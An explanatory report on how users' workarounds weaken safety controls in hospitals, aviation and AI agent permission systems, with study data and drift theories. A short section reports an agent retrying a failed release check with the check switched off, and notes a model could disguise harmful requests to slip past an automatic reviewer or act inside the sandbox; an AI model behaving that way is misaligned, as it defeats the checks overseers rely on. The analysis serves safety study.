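# How frontline users' workarounds change the safety controls on deployed AI systems

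## Safety controls in daily use and the ways people change them

A safety control is any device, rule, alarm or approval step meant to stop a system or its user from causing harm. Hospitals, airlines, factories and armies have long relied on such controls. Labs, the companies that develop AI models, now build controls into AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. A control's frontline users are the people who work with it day to day, such as nurses, pilots, machine operators, soldiers and programmers. They adjust it by dismissing a warning, switching an alarm off for a while, loosening a setting or adding a check of their own, and each change alters the protection the control gives.

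A safety control is designed around assumptions about how people will work. A barcode check on hospital drugs, for instance, works best when the nurse, the patient, the drug and the computer are all in one room. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals and found computer carts that did not fit into patients' rooms. Nurses left the cart in the corridor, scanned the drugs there, and took the scanner in to the patient. If the patient was the wrong one, the alarm meant to prevent the error appeared on the screen in the corridor, where the nurse could not see it.

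Those nurses used a workaround, an informal way of getting work done that departs from how the designers meant people to use the control. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, fewer than a third of which defined the term. It defines a workaround as behaviour that may differ from the organisation's prescribed procedure and that gets around a real or perceived obstacle to reach a goal. Koppel and colleagues emphasise the departure from rules and designers' intentions, and treat "violation" as a synonym. The obstacle is worth keeping in the definition, because without it a workaround looks like plain disobedience. Debono and colleagues also recognise that a workaround can undermine or support a patient's safety.

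### Four controls

The barcode check is meant to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route and time before a nurse gives a drug. The nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the patient's medication record. If they don't match, the computer sounds or displays an alert, and the nurse either corrects the mistake or goes ahead and records a reason.

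The **cockpit terrain warning** system compares the aircraft's GPS position with a database of the ground below. According to *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)*, a page in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, it must look ahead along and below the flight path and give both a visible and an audible signal. It protects against a crew flying a working aircraft into a hillside they have not noticed.

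An interlock is a device that prevents a machine or process from running unless a safe condition is met. On a machine guard, it is typically a switch on the door or cover around the moving parts. The machine stops when someone opens the door or cover, and it will not start again until the door or cover is closed.

With a **permission prompt**, an AI agent asks for a person's approval before it takes an action. In Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the prompt shows the proposed command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The person can approve, refuse, or approve and choose not to be asked about this kind of request again.

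### The permission settings of AI agents

That last answer creates an allow-rule, a setting that lets the agent take a type of action without asking. In Claude Code, an allow-rule for a command usually holds for every later session in the same project, whereas approval to edit files lapses when the session ends. Users can also write ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block an action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow-rules, and applies the first match, so an allow-rule cannot override a deny rule. The program around the model enforces these rules, whatever the model attempts.

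The broader an allow-rule is, the more protection it removes. A rule that covers only the command for listing past changes to the code removes very little. A rule that covers every command beginning with "python" removes nearly all of it, because the agent can write and run any program in the Python programming language. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had set this rule for Codex, the company's programming agent. Such a rule is a blanket approval, which permits in advance a class of actions so broad that the user cannot foresee what it will include.

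The permission mode sits above the individual rules and sets the baseline for a session. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. Bypass mode drops nearly all prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only on an isolated machine where the agent cannot do damage. By late November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so the second model handles most approvals for programmers there who change no settings. Codex offers a similar reviewer, but in June 2026 it still sent approval requests to the user by default.

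The labels on these settings do not always match what the system does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that the products tended either to prompt people often or to rely on an AI reviewer that users could barely see or steer. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. A control may therefore be weaker than the screen suggests even when the user has done nothing to weaken it.

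Another control is the sandbox, an enclosed workspace in which the operating system limits which files the agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask. The agent can do ordinary work inside the sandbox without a prompt, and it asks before acting outside. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions that Trębacz and colleagues give as an illustration, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode.

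The sandbox works even when nobody is paying attention, but its protection depends on what the agent is allowed to reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that limits on files and limits on the network are each of little use alone, because an agent that can read a private key and contact any address can send the key away. Users change these limits too. Each extra folder or address they allow makes the agent more useful but also gives it access to more, and the python rule described above let Codex run Python commands outside the sandbox altogether.

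### Override, bypass and extension

An **override** means proceeding past a single warning or refusal while the control stays on. Suppose a doctor orders 10 mg of a drug and the pharmacy sends a 20 mg tablet. When the nurse scans the tablet, the computer alerts her that it does not match the order. She halves the tablet, gives the correct dose and types in the reason, and the computer still runs the full check on the next drug.

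A **bypass** switches a control off or routes work around it, temporarily or permanently. Pilots at Hageland Aviation, an airline in Alaska, could fly as low as 500 feet above the ground by day, but their terrain warning began to sound when the ground ahead came within 700 feet of the aircraft's altitude. This caused nuisance alarms, which sound when nothing needs to be done. *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan* (Frantz, 2018) reported that the pilots routinely silenced them when flying low. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the switch they used cut off all the terrain alerts. The alerts stayed off until the pilot restored them, so a pilot who silenced an alarm about a visible ridge would also get no warning about a later ridge hidden in cloud.

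An **extension** is a check, rule or routine that users add to a control themselves. For example, Claude Code's auto mode normally lets the agent send finished code to the project's shared repository without asking. A programmer who wants to look at the code first can add an ask rule for that command, which makes the agent stop and ask each time. But the rule matches the wording of the command, and Anthropic cautions that it may not trigger if the same program is started in a different form, so the programmer may be less protected than they think.

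None of these words implies misconduct. The barcode software has a menu for override reasons, the cockpit has a switch for silencing alerts, and the labs offer allow-rules. Whether an override or a bypass is also a workaround depends on what the designer intended and on what the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) has told its staff. This can be hard to establish. Frantz noted, for example, that Hageland gave its pilots no formal guidance on when to silence the alerts or when to restore them.

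Another change, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, fits none of the three very well. People who approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, stop paying close attention. The prompt still appears, the person still answers it, and no setting has changed. Hospitals have the same problem with high-risk drugs, for which many require a second nurse to confirm the name and dose. Koppel and colleagues found second nurses who confirmed without looking at the drugs, and counted this as a workaround. That seems right, because the check the hospital wanted never took place.

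### Attackers and evasive models

The people in all these examples have legitimate access to the system and usually want to get a job done. Debono and colleagues made the same distinction when they excluded deliberately malicious violations from their review. Attackers who break in and AI models that evade oversight on their own are separate subjects.

For AI agents, the three can be hard to tell apart from the outside because each may have the same result, such as a deleted file. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, or it may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, a technique called prompt injection. Or it may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Overeager agents come closest to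 the human case. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a check failed before a software release and the agent tried again with the check turned off. There, the agent itself bypassed the control, and no frontline user had changed anything.

A control that a user switches off for convenience is also off when an attacker tries something. Anthropic states that bypass mode gives no protection against prompt injection, so a programmer who chose it to save time has also made an attacker's work easier. But a control that works well for tired users may still do little against a model that is hiding its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues say this of their own automatic reviewer, because such a model could phrase a harmful request so that it looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

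### Why the kind of evidence matters

Accident investigators start with accidents, so they see the workarounds that ended badly. The NTSB examined the terrain switch because a Hageland aircraft had hit a mountain ridge in October 2016, and it concluded that the crew had probably silenced the alerts. But if pilots at the company did this routinely, the alerts were also off on many flights that landed safely, which investigators do not normally examine. Looking only at the crash therefore makes using the switch seem far more dangerous than it would if every flight were counted.

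Researchers who follow nurses around a ward mostly see workarounds that end well, because serious harm is rare on any one shift. Koppel and colleagues used analysis to link each workaround to the errors it might cause, but they did not count injured patients. People may also behave differently when they are watched, so the Dutch study *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation, in which staff do not know what the observer is looking for. Much of what researchers know about nurses' workarounds comes from observation and interviews. Of the 58 studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed, 20 combined the two methods, and only one relied on computer records alone.

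Computer records cover far more acts than any observer could, including acts that turned out well as well as those that turned out badly, but they don't show why people acted as they did. In one month at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses overrode the check on roughly 32,000 doses. For about three quarters of these, the log held only a note that the barcode would not scan, which could have been due to the label, the scanner or something else. Many workarounds leave no distinct trace. The researchers listed 15 types but found evidence in the logs for only three, which did not include muting the alarm. Records of AI agents have the same gap. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure includes both users who read the command and users who just pressed the key.

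## Theories of why use departs from design

Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan and Scott Snook each explain drift, in which normal practice gradually moves away from the designed procedure without anyone deciding to change it. Steven Alter treats a workaround as a decision someone makes when something blocks their work. The theories differ on which controls will weaken and what would stop them from weakening.

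### Pressure from cost and effort

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research into industrial accidents by Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He describes work as movement within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. Instructions never settle every detail, so people constantly try small variations. They soon learn which ones save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary.

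Signs of danger should discourage workers from bypassing a safety control, but often there are none. Hazardous systems have several defences in case one fails, so breaching a single defence usually has no visible effect. A worker who silences an alarm notices only that the noise has stopped. Whether silencing it was safe depends partly on whether other people have maintained their own defences, which the worker can't see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different people had made separate decisions about loading, passenger numbers, docking and schedules, each trying to save money in their own area.

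If Rasmussen is right, we should expect departures mostly to reduce work and cost, and to be worst on controls whose failure nobody notices. We should also expect people to use up any extra safety margin, as drivers do when they adapt to anti-lock brakes, and safety campaigns to help only while they last. Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to show people where the limits of safe operation are and let them practise working near them.

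The permission settings of AI agents seem to show how use departs from design. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 agent products and found that "always allow" clicks widen an agent's permissions over time, with no systematic way to narrow them. This is partly because of how the software works, since widening permissions takes one click and narrowing them means searching through the settings. Time pressure also gives users a reason to click "always allow".

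The theory's weak point is that nobody knows exactly where the edge of safety lies. The teaching page *Rasmussen and practical drift* notes that the edge is blurred and moves, and that accidents are too rare to locate it. If a company drifts for ten years without an accident, a defender of the theory can always reply that the company hasn't reached the edge yet. To test the theory, someone would have to measure the remaining margin directly.

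### Getting used to a departure

Vaughan, a sociologist, studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost on an unusually cold day in 1986 when seals called O-rings failed completely in a booster rocket. *Rasmussen and practical drift* recounts that the seals had been damaged on 14 of the 24 previous flights, although the design goal was no joint failures at all. Engineers tracked the damage, but it had never led to an accident, so people came to think it wasn't dangerous and managers signed waivers.

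Vaughan called this the **normalization of deviance**, in which people become so used to a departure that they no longer see it as one. Ansell adds in *Disaster Incubation* that professional and managerial cultures make the new view of the risk respectable, and that "structural secrecy", the splitting up of information between groups, reinforces it. Unlike workers in Rasmussen's model, who may know they are cutting a corner, workers in Vaughan's have stopped thinking of it that way. Insiders therefore won't mention the practice when a researcher asks about violations, though it might startle a newcomer. Formal approval doesn't prevent normalization either, since NASA's managers had signed the waivers.

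The Challenger case differs from that of a nurse using a scanner or a programmer answering an approval prompt. NASA's engineers had physical evidence of trouble from most flights and had to explain it away. A programmer who approves commands without reading them will usually see no trouble, so there is even less to interrupt the habit.

Snook, an organisational theorist and former military engineer, developed his theory of **practical drift** from the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters by American fighters over Iraq. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents* that nobody had told the fighter pilots about an exception to the entry rules. In the trade magazine ISHN's account of drift, planners write rules for the worst case, in which every part of the organisation depends closely on every other. Employees follow these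 rules at first, partly to avoid punishment. With experience they start taking risks to get the job done, and eventually this becomes normal.

On most days the groups in an organisation depend little on each other, so each can settle into its own routine without causing harm. These routines become dangerous when one group suddenly has to rely on another to follow the written rule. The first group acts as if the second still follows it, but the second stopped long ago.

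Suppose a programmer approves an agent's commands without reading them because a colleague checks all code before release. The colleague only skims the code, assuming the programmer has vetted every step. Either habit might be fairly safe if the other person checked thoroughly. On Snook's theory, a group's own safety record is therefore weak evidence of whether its routine is safe, and accidents should cluster where one group's work meets another's.

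### Workarounds as decisions

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) describes how people decide whether to use a workaround. Someone sees that a rule, a fault or a missing resource is keeping them from a goal. They think of ways around it, which takes some knowledge of the system. They weigh the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each, including the chance of being caught, then choose one or carry on as before. The consequences may be local or affect people elsewhere.

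This theory gives managers more to act on than the others do, because removing the obstacle also removes the reason for the workaround. If managers add monitoring but leave the obstacle in place, people may get better at appearing to comply. Alter collected several such cases. In one, a quality-control group required forms about project plans, and staff sometimes filled them with invalid data to gain time. In another, workers sped through compulsory training by repeatedly pressing the return key.

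Alter acknowledges that he has done little to test his theory. He built it to fit published examples, so it isn't surprising that they fit, and many of the original accounts had too little detail to confirm that people went through the steps it describes. He also found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but didn't attempt. Without such cases, it is hard to know whether weighing the risks ever leads people to decide against a workaround.

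Alter's definition is also very broad, covering everything from a nurse's improvisation to fraud. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers have used "workaround" to mean different things, which casts doubt on some of the theory built on the term. Yet Alter's definition leaves out changes that come from inattention, so a programmer who stops reading prompts has adopted a workaround only if they decided to stop. Approval fatigue is therefore easier to explain with Rasmussen or Vaughan than with Alter.

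### Erosion or adaptation

Researchers in this field agree that people depart from written procedures, but disagree about whether this is usually bad. One view is that departures gradually reduce safety. *Drifting into failure* (Pruchnicki and Dekker, 2013) examines theories of the period before an accident, when norms shift, margins shrink and risk grows without anyone recognising it.

Erik Hollnagel takes the other view, along with the resilience school, a group of safety researchers who study how people keep imperfect systems working. Designers can't foresee every situation, so someone has to fill the gaps. In a 2009 passage that *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, Hollnagel says these adjustments normally produce "a drift to success", as people gradually learn to handle uncertainty.

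Some of the best evidence for Hollnagel's view comes from Rasmussen, who points out that civil servants can go on strike by following all their rules. He also cites research showing that nuclear plant operators repeatedly modified their instructions, and he considers such violations quite rational given the workload and time limits. Sidney Dekker, who co-wrote the paper on drift, said in 2004 that deviations may be as common before a safe outcome as before an accident.

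Suppose pilots had silenced the terrain alarm in 60% of crashes on low flights. If they also silence it on 60% of the low flights that land safely, the crashes are no reason to blame the habit. If they silence it on only 10% of those safe flights, the habit looks very dangerous.

Researchers could test whether departures erode safety or are useful adaptations by comparing them with rule-following under similar conditions, including cases that ended well. If departures erode safety, they should lead to more harm or leave less safety margin, and the margin should shrink as the practice spreads. If they are useful adaptations, outcomes should be at least as good as under the rule, and people should depart mainly where the rule fits the situation badly.

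This comparison is hard to make fairly. People often depart from procedure because things are already going wrong, which makes departures look more dangerous than they are. They also depart from it when a job seems easy, which makes departures look safer than they are. Serious accidents are rare, so researchers would have to measure something more common, such as how many other defences were still working. If Snook is right, an average over ordinary days could also look reassuring even though the same departures would be dangerous when two groups have to rely on each other.

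Neither view is likely to hold for every control. People adapt well when they get quick and accurate information about the danger. A driver who takes a bend too fast feels the car slide and slows down next time. Someone who stops reading permission prompts immediately finds out how much time it saves but learns almost nothing about the risk.

### What careful review costs

If a programmer gets 200 permission prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to review each one properly, the reviews would take 50 minutes a day, so the temptation to skip them can be strong. Two hundred prompts is plausible, since Wang and colleagues say that a single task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens.

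Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. The programmer will see one about every 50 working days, after roughly 42 hours of careful review. The actual rate of dangerous prompts can't be inferred from measured approval rates, because people refuse prompts for many reasons besides danger.

Reviewing is worth the programmer's time only if

*chance that a prompt is dangerous × chance that review catches it × hours lost if it goes through > hours spent reviewing one prompt.*

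The break-even loss is about 42 hours if careful review catches every dangerous prompt, and about 83 hours if it catches half. So if the agent could destroy at most an afternoon's work, it is sensible for the programmer to approve everything and occasionally lose the afternoon, even though this looks careless in the log.

The answer changes when most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the dangerous command would delete a customer's records and cause 1,000 hours of work, only 10 of them for the programmer. Spending 42 hours on review to prevent that is worthwhile for the group as a whole, but not for the programmer, who would save only 10 hours. A programmer who considers only their own time will therefore approve commands without reviewing them in both cases, and in the second case that is the wrong choice for everyone else.

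Alter gives a real case in which a workaround contributed to problems for people who had no part in it. At an AT&T switching station that handled telephone traffic for New York's airports, the warnings about battery power had been disabled because of false alarms. This was one of many causes of a failure that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers.

By the same calculation, the programmer would have good reason to read carefully if a filter removed 95% of the prompts and kept all the dangerous ones. They would then spend about two hours on review for each dangerous prompt, less than the 10 hours of their own time at stake. Making them bear more of the customer's loss could also change their choice, but they would still have to spend 50 minutes a day reading prompts.

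The calculation leaves out that many people care about harm to others, and that a programmer may spot an obviously destructive command at a glance. But the programmer doesn't know the true rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, there is an 82% chance of getting through the first ten working days without meeting a dangerous one. By then the programmer has seen 2,000 harmless prompts, which is the kind of experience that drives Vaughan's mechanism.

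### The theories against hospital interviews

A 2025 study by a German research team, *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, allows a partial test. Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues interviewed 14 physicians, 9 nurses and 3 health technology specialists at three hospitals in Germany and one in the United States. They identified 18 causes of workarounds. Fourteen act directly and concern the organisation, the people or the computer system. The other four (regulation, funding, software suppliers and hospital management) shape the conditions staff work under.

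Alter's theory fits these findings, because each workaround followed an obstacle. Staff shared logins because there were too few computers and logging in was slow. They wrote on paper when the system was down, and they built their own spreadsheet when it couldn't track requests for rehabilitation. But these cases support the theory less strongly than they seem to, because the researchers chose people who had experience of workarounds and asked them for their reasons, which favours a theory about reasons. The researchers also organised their results with the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model that Alter had built on too.

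Rasmussen's theory gets mixed support. Low funding, thin staffing and growing documentation duties closely resemble his pressures of cost and effort. But some workarounds created extra work. Clinicians who distrusted the stored data sometimes repeated diagnostic tests, and notes made on paper had to be entered into the computer later, often after the shift had ended. A simple pull towards least effort doesn't explain these workarounds, because people were saving time at the busiest moment or trying to be sure of a result.

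The interviews provide less evidence about Vaughan's account of normalization. One person explained a workaround as "the way I have always done it", which sounds like normalization, but a single round of interviews can't show whether a standard has shifted over time. Staff are also unlikely to report a departure they no longer notice.

The study also cannot settle the dispute between erosion and adaptation. Several clinicians said they cut back on documentation to give patients more attention, as Hollnagel might expect, but Doctor and colleagues did not measure what happened to the patients. The American hospital had more staff, more money and closer support from its software supplier, and people there used the system differently, but because the study did not count workarounds, it does not show whether they worked around the system less. Also, much of what staff avoided was record-keeping,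 which protects patients less directly than a barcode check does.

The clearest match with Snook's theory is a clinician who often left out the status or detailed history of patients who were going to be admitted anyway. The clinician was confident that someone on the ward would document everything thoroughly again. That is safe as long as the ward does so, but its staff could just as easily assume that the history had been taken properly the first time.

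## What observers saw on hospital wards

Much of the observational evidence on workarounds concerns the barcode check that nurses run before giving a drug. Hospitals write down the correct sequence of steps, so an observer can compare it with what a nurse does and can often see what got in the way.

### Taped barcodes and dead batteries

Koppel and colleagues worked between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29, sat in on staff meetings and read a month of override records. They also used a list, made by staff at the Midwestern hospital, of 202 ways that giving a drug could go wrong, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

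Observers found 15 types of workaround. Seven skip a step, seven change or add a step, and one takes the steps in the wrong order. Some nurses, for example, scanned copies of patients' wristband barcodes. Staff had stuck these copies on doorframes, clipboards and the scanner, and in supply rooms, and some nurses wore several on a sleeve. When a nurse scans a copy, the computer records that it has confirmed the patient, even if the nurse then walks to the wrong bed. A hospital that judged its wards by their scanning rates would count this as full compliance.

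Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a similar case, from the first time its author watched a nurse use a newly installed system. The drug's label was smudged, so the nurse copied and pasted the label from the hospital's ordering software. The computer then checked the order against information copied from that same order, so it would have approved whatever drug the nurse was holding.

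Koppel and colleagues traced the 15 workarounds to 31 probable causes, which they grouped under technology, tasks, the organisation, patients and surroundings. Technology and the organisation each contributed to all 15 workarounds. Many causes were mundane. Scanners beeped for both correct and wrong scans, so nurses confused the beeps or stopped listening. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by stickers reminding staff to scan them. After a few batteries failed, staff kept every device on charge, which wore the batteries out faster, and one hospital group eventually replaced all of them.

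The override records support this picture, at least where they are specific. In one month at the East Coast hospitals, nurses overrode the check on 10.3% of the drugs they charted and 4.2% of the patients. About 60% of the patient overrides came from missing or unreadable wristbands, and another 22% from equipment failures such as flat batteries. Telling nurses to comply would not have fixed either problem. The software also logs an override when a nurse cannot scan the barcode at all, so an override doesn't always mean that a nurse dismissed a warning.

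In a later year, the same hospitals recorded 23,828 mismatch alerts that apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, or nearly four for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient. If mismatches were equally common among the drugs nurses gave without a confirming scan, about 125 a month would have got past the check. This estimate is rough. The true number would be lower if nurses read labels more carefully when they can't scan them, and higher if they skip scans mostly when they are rushed and more likely to pick up the wrong drug.

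The problems persisted as the technology matured. In a 2021 study discussed by Patient Safety Solutions, Mulac and colleagues found that nurses did not scan 29% of drugs and 20% of wristbands. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of interview and observation studies, lists missing barcodes, inflexible software and interruptions among the main obstacles.

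### Counting workarounds in four Dutch hospitals

Koppel and colleagues described what nurses did and why, but could not say how often each workaround happened or whether it led to mistakes. A Dutch team set out to measure both. Between 2014 and 2016, three pharmacy students who had passed an exam in observation followed 272 nurses on their drug rounds. They worked in four of the eight Dutch hospitals that had barcode checks when the team planned the study. After each round, they compared their notes with the hospital's procedure and counted departures from it as workarounds. They obtained complete records of 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients.

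Two papers give different figures for how common workarounds were in the same 5,793 medication administrations. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports 66% in its abstract, without a count. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports 62.7%, or 3,633 administrations with at least one workaround, and cites the first paper for that count. The 66% probably reflects a slip or a different way of counting in the abstract. The 62.7% figure is safer because readers can check the division.

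Both figures are far above the 10.3% in the American records, mainly because the American figure covers only overrides that the software logged. The Dutch observers also counted cases where nurses scanned drugs for several patients at once or well before giving them, which can leave a normal-looking record. The closest Dutch equivalent to the American figure is procedural workarounds, mostly not scanning at all. These made up 36% of the workarounds, or about 23% of all administrations. That is still about twice the American rate, but the hospitals, software and decade were all different.

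Another 28% of the Dutch workarounds involved trouble scanning the patient, for instance because the patient had no barcoded wristband. More experienced nurses were no less likely to use workarounds than newer ones, which suggests that the workarounds were not just a result of nurses still learning the system.

### Busy nurses and odds ratios

The strongest association in the Dutch data was with staffing. The researchers divided the number of occupied beds on a ward by the number of registered nurses on the shift, and compared shifts with five or fewer patients per nurse to shifts with six or more.

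| Patients per nurse | With a workaround | Without | Share with a workaround | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | 1,412 | 1,755 | 45% | 0.80 |
| Six or more | 2,221 | 405 | 85% | 5.48 |

The **odds** of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. An **odds ratio** divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Here the ratio is 5.48 divided by 0.80, or about 6.8.

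The published figure is 5.61 because the researchers adjusted for possible differences between busy and quiet shifts, such as the time of day, the type of ward and how the patient took the drug. Their model also accounted for repeated observations of the same nurses and wards. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.90 to 10.83, but even the low end is a large effect.

In the raw counts, workarounds rose from 45% on quiet shifts to 85%, slightly less than double. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare, so the odds ratio of 5.61 does not mean that workarounds were more than five times as likely.

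The comparison between busy and quiet shifts is partly a comparison between hospitals. Nurses averaged four and five patients at two of the hospitals and six and seven at the other two, and each hospital used a different supplier's software. If the two busier hospitals also had clumsier scanners, some of the apparent effect of workload would come from the equipment. The study's adjustment for wards and nurses may correct for only part of this.

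The time of day also suggests that workload matters, though less directly. Nurses used workarounds in 94% of administrations on the evening round, between 6 and 10 p.m., against 54% in the early morning. Workarounds were still more likely in the evening after the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per nurse, with an odds ratio of 3.60. Either something else about evenings matters, or a ward average is too crude to show how stretched a particular nurse was.

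The Dutch team found no significant link between workarounds and the share of a hospital's drugs that carried a barcode. This seems to contradict Koppel and colleagues, who had found missing barcodes to be a frequent cause of workarounds. But the Dutch study compared only four hospitals and could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.47 to 3.15, which is compatible with anything from about half the odds of a workaround to about triple.

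### Do the workarounds cause the errors?

Van der Veen and colleagues found that errors were more common when nurses used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If nurses made errors in 10% of administrations without a workaround, that ratio would imply errors in about 25% of those with one. This is the best evidence from the wards that workarounds weaken the protection, but it doesn't prove it.

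Heavy workload could produce the same pattern even if skipping the scan did no harm. A nurse with eight patients is more likely both to skip the scan and to forget a drug. Suppose nurses use workarounds for 45% of doses on quiet shifts and 85% on busy ones, as in the Dutch counts. Suppose they also make errors with 5% of doses on quiet shifts and 20% on busy ones, whether or not they scan. If quiet and busy shifts have equal numbers of doses, errors will occur in about 15% of doses with a workaround and 8% of those without. That is an odds ratio of about 1.9, even though the workarounds in this example cause no errors.

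Researchers call this confounding. Adjustment can remove it only to the extent that they have measured its source. If they know only the number of patients per nurse on a ward, they can't tell that one nurse had just dealt with a fall while a colleague had a quiet hour.

The kinds of error also leave doubt about whether skipping the scan caused them. Of the errors van der Veen and colleagues recorded, 78% were omissions, in which the patient did not get a drug the doctor had ordered. Only 8% involved a drug nobody had ordered, and 6% a wrong dose. A barcode scan is best at catching a wrong drug, dose or patient. It does little about a drug the nurse never picks up, so many of the omissions may have come from the same rush that led the nurse to skip the scan.

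But some workarounds can directly cause missed doses. Koppel and colleagues saw nurses record a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it, because the software requested the record right after the scan. If the patient then refuses the tablet or the nurse is called away, the record shows a dose the patient never received, and nothing prompts anyone to give it.

The workarounds probably cause some of the extra errors, but the ratio of 3.06 may well overstate how many. An experiment could narrow this down. The Dutch team suggests having pharmacy technicians give the drugs on randomly chosen wards. If workarounds and errors both fell, that would show that relieving nurses helps, but the researchers would still have to separate the effect of more scanning from that of less rushing.

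### How nurses justify a departure

Nurses often describe their workarounds as part of caring for patients properly. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) draws on 91 observed shifts, 46 interviews and seven focus groups on six wards in two Australian hospitals. The fieldwork probably dates from around 2010, judging by the ethics approval numbers. The researchers mapped each hospital's official process for giving drugs with its electronic record system, watched for where nurses departed from it, and asked them why.

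Some of the clearest conflicts involved infection control. The rules required nurses to take the computer cart to the bedside, but a cart taken into the room of a patient with a resistant infection can spread it to the next patient. One nurse who had left the cart at the door said she had to weigh one risk against the other. Nurses who did this often added a check to make up for the one their workaround had removed. They labelled the medicine cups with the patient's details, or a colleague stood in the doorway and read the record aloud while the nurse prepared the drugs.

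In other cases the competing demand was time. Some drugs needed two nurses at the bedside, and one nurse said that if they did this for every intravenous drug, patients would die waiting for their medicines. She always took a second nurse along for the most dangerous drugs and used her judgement for the others. Her approach is sensible if she can tell which drugs are dangerous, but a second nurse should also catch errors that the first doesn't expect.

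One nurse took it as a sign of respect and professional trust when a colleague signed as witness without watching her give the drug. But an independent check works only if the checker doesn't rely on trust, so this control may weaken as two nurses get on better. Casual nurses who moved between wards said they followed the local custom, which helps to explain how a workaround outlasts the people who started it.

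The hospitals also differed in how they displayed warnings about overdue drugs. At one hospital, the warning appeared beside the patient's name on a list that all staff could see, and each patient had a named nurse. Nurses there took the warning as a public sign that they were not coping. At the other hospital, the warning appeared only inside the patient's chart and a team shared the work. Nurses there mostly saw it as a useful reminder.

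To avoid being late, nurses at both hospitals sometimes prepared drugs for several patients in advance, marked each cup with a bed number and carried the cups round together. This saves time but weakens the identity check, because patients can change beds and cups can go to the wrong person. A control on one kind of error can therefore lead people to weaken a control on another, and designers who test each control separately are unlikely to notice.

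Colleagues said that nurses on the wards known for following every rule often worked through their breaks and stayed late. On other wards, nurses believed that managers ignored workarounds but would not defend anyone if a patient came to harm.

These accounts explain the behaviour well, but they are weaker evidence that it was safe. The researchers studied how nurses felt and did not compare patient outcomes. A nurse who believes a shortcut is harmless will usually see nothing to change her mind, for the reasons Rasmussen gives. She may also explain the shortcut sincerely but leave out that it lets her finish on time.

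Lichtner and Dowding point out in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the barcode system can prevent an error only if the nurse completes every verification step before giving the drug, and does so for one patient at a time. Scanning afterwards produces a complete record but doesn't protect the patient. This gives a more useful test of a workaround than the nurse's sincerity. By that standard, scanning a barcode on a doorframe defeats the check, whereas reading the record aloud from the doorway still serves much of its purpose, because two people compare the drug with the order before the patient takes it.

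### Nurses and an AI warning system

Staff have to do similar work when a hospital introduces AI. An early and well-documented case is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using in its emergency department in November 2018. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Sepsis Watch uses machine learning to estimate each patient's risk from their medical record. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines how the staff took up the system.

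Under the official plan, the hospital's rapid response nurses monitored the risk scores on a tablet. Their usual job was to go to patients elsewhere in the hospital who were suddenly getting worse. When the model flagged someone in the emergency department, a nurse phoned the doctor in charge of that patient. The doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis, and the nurse then checked whether the treatment was going ahead.

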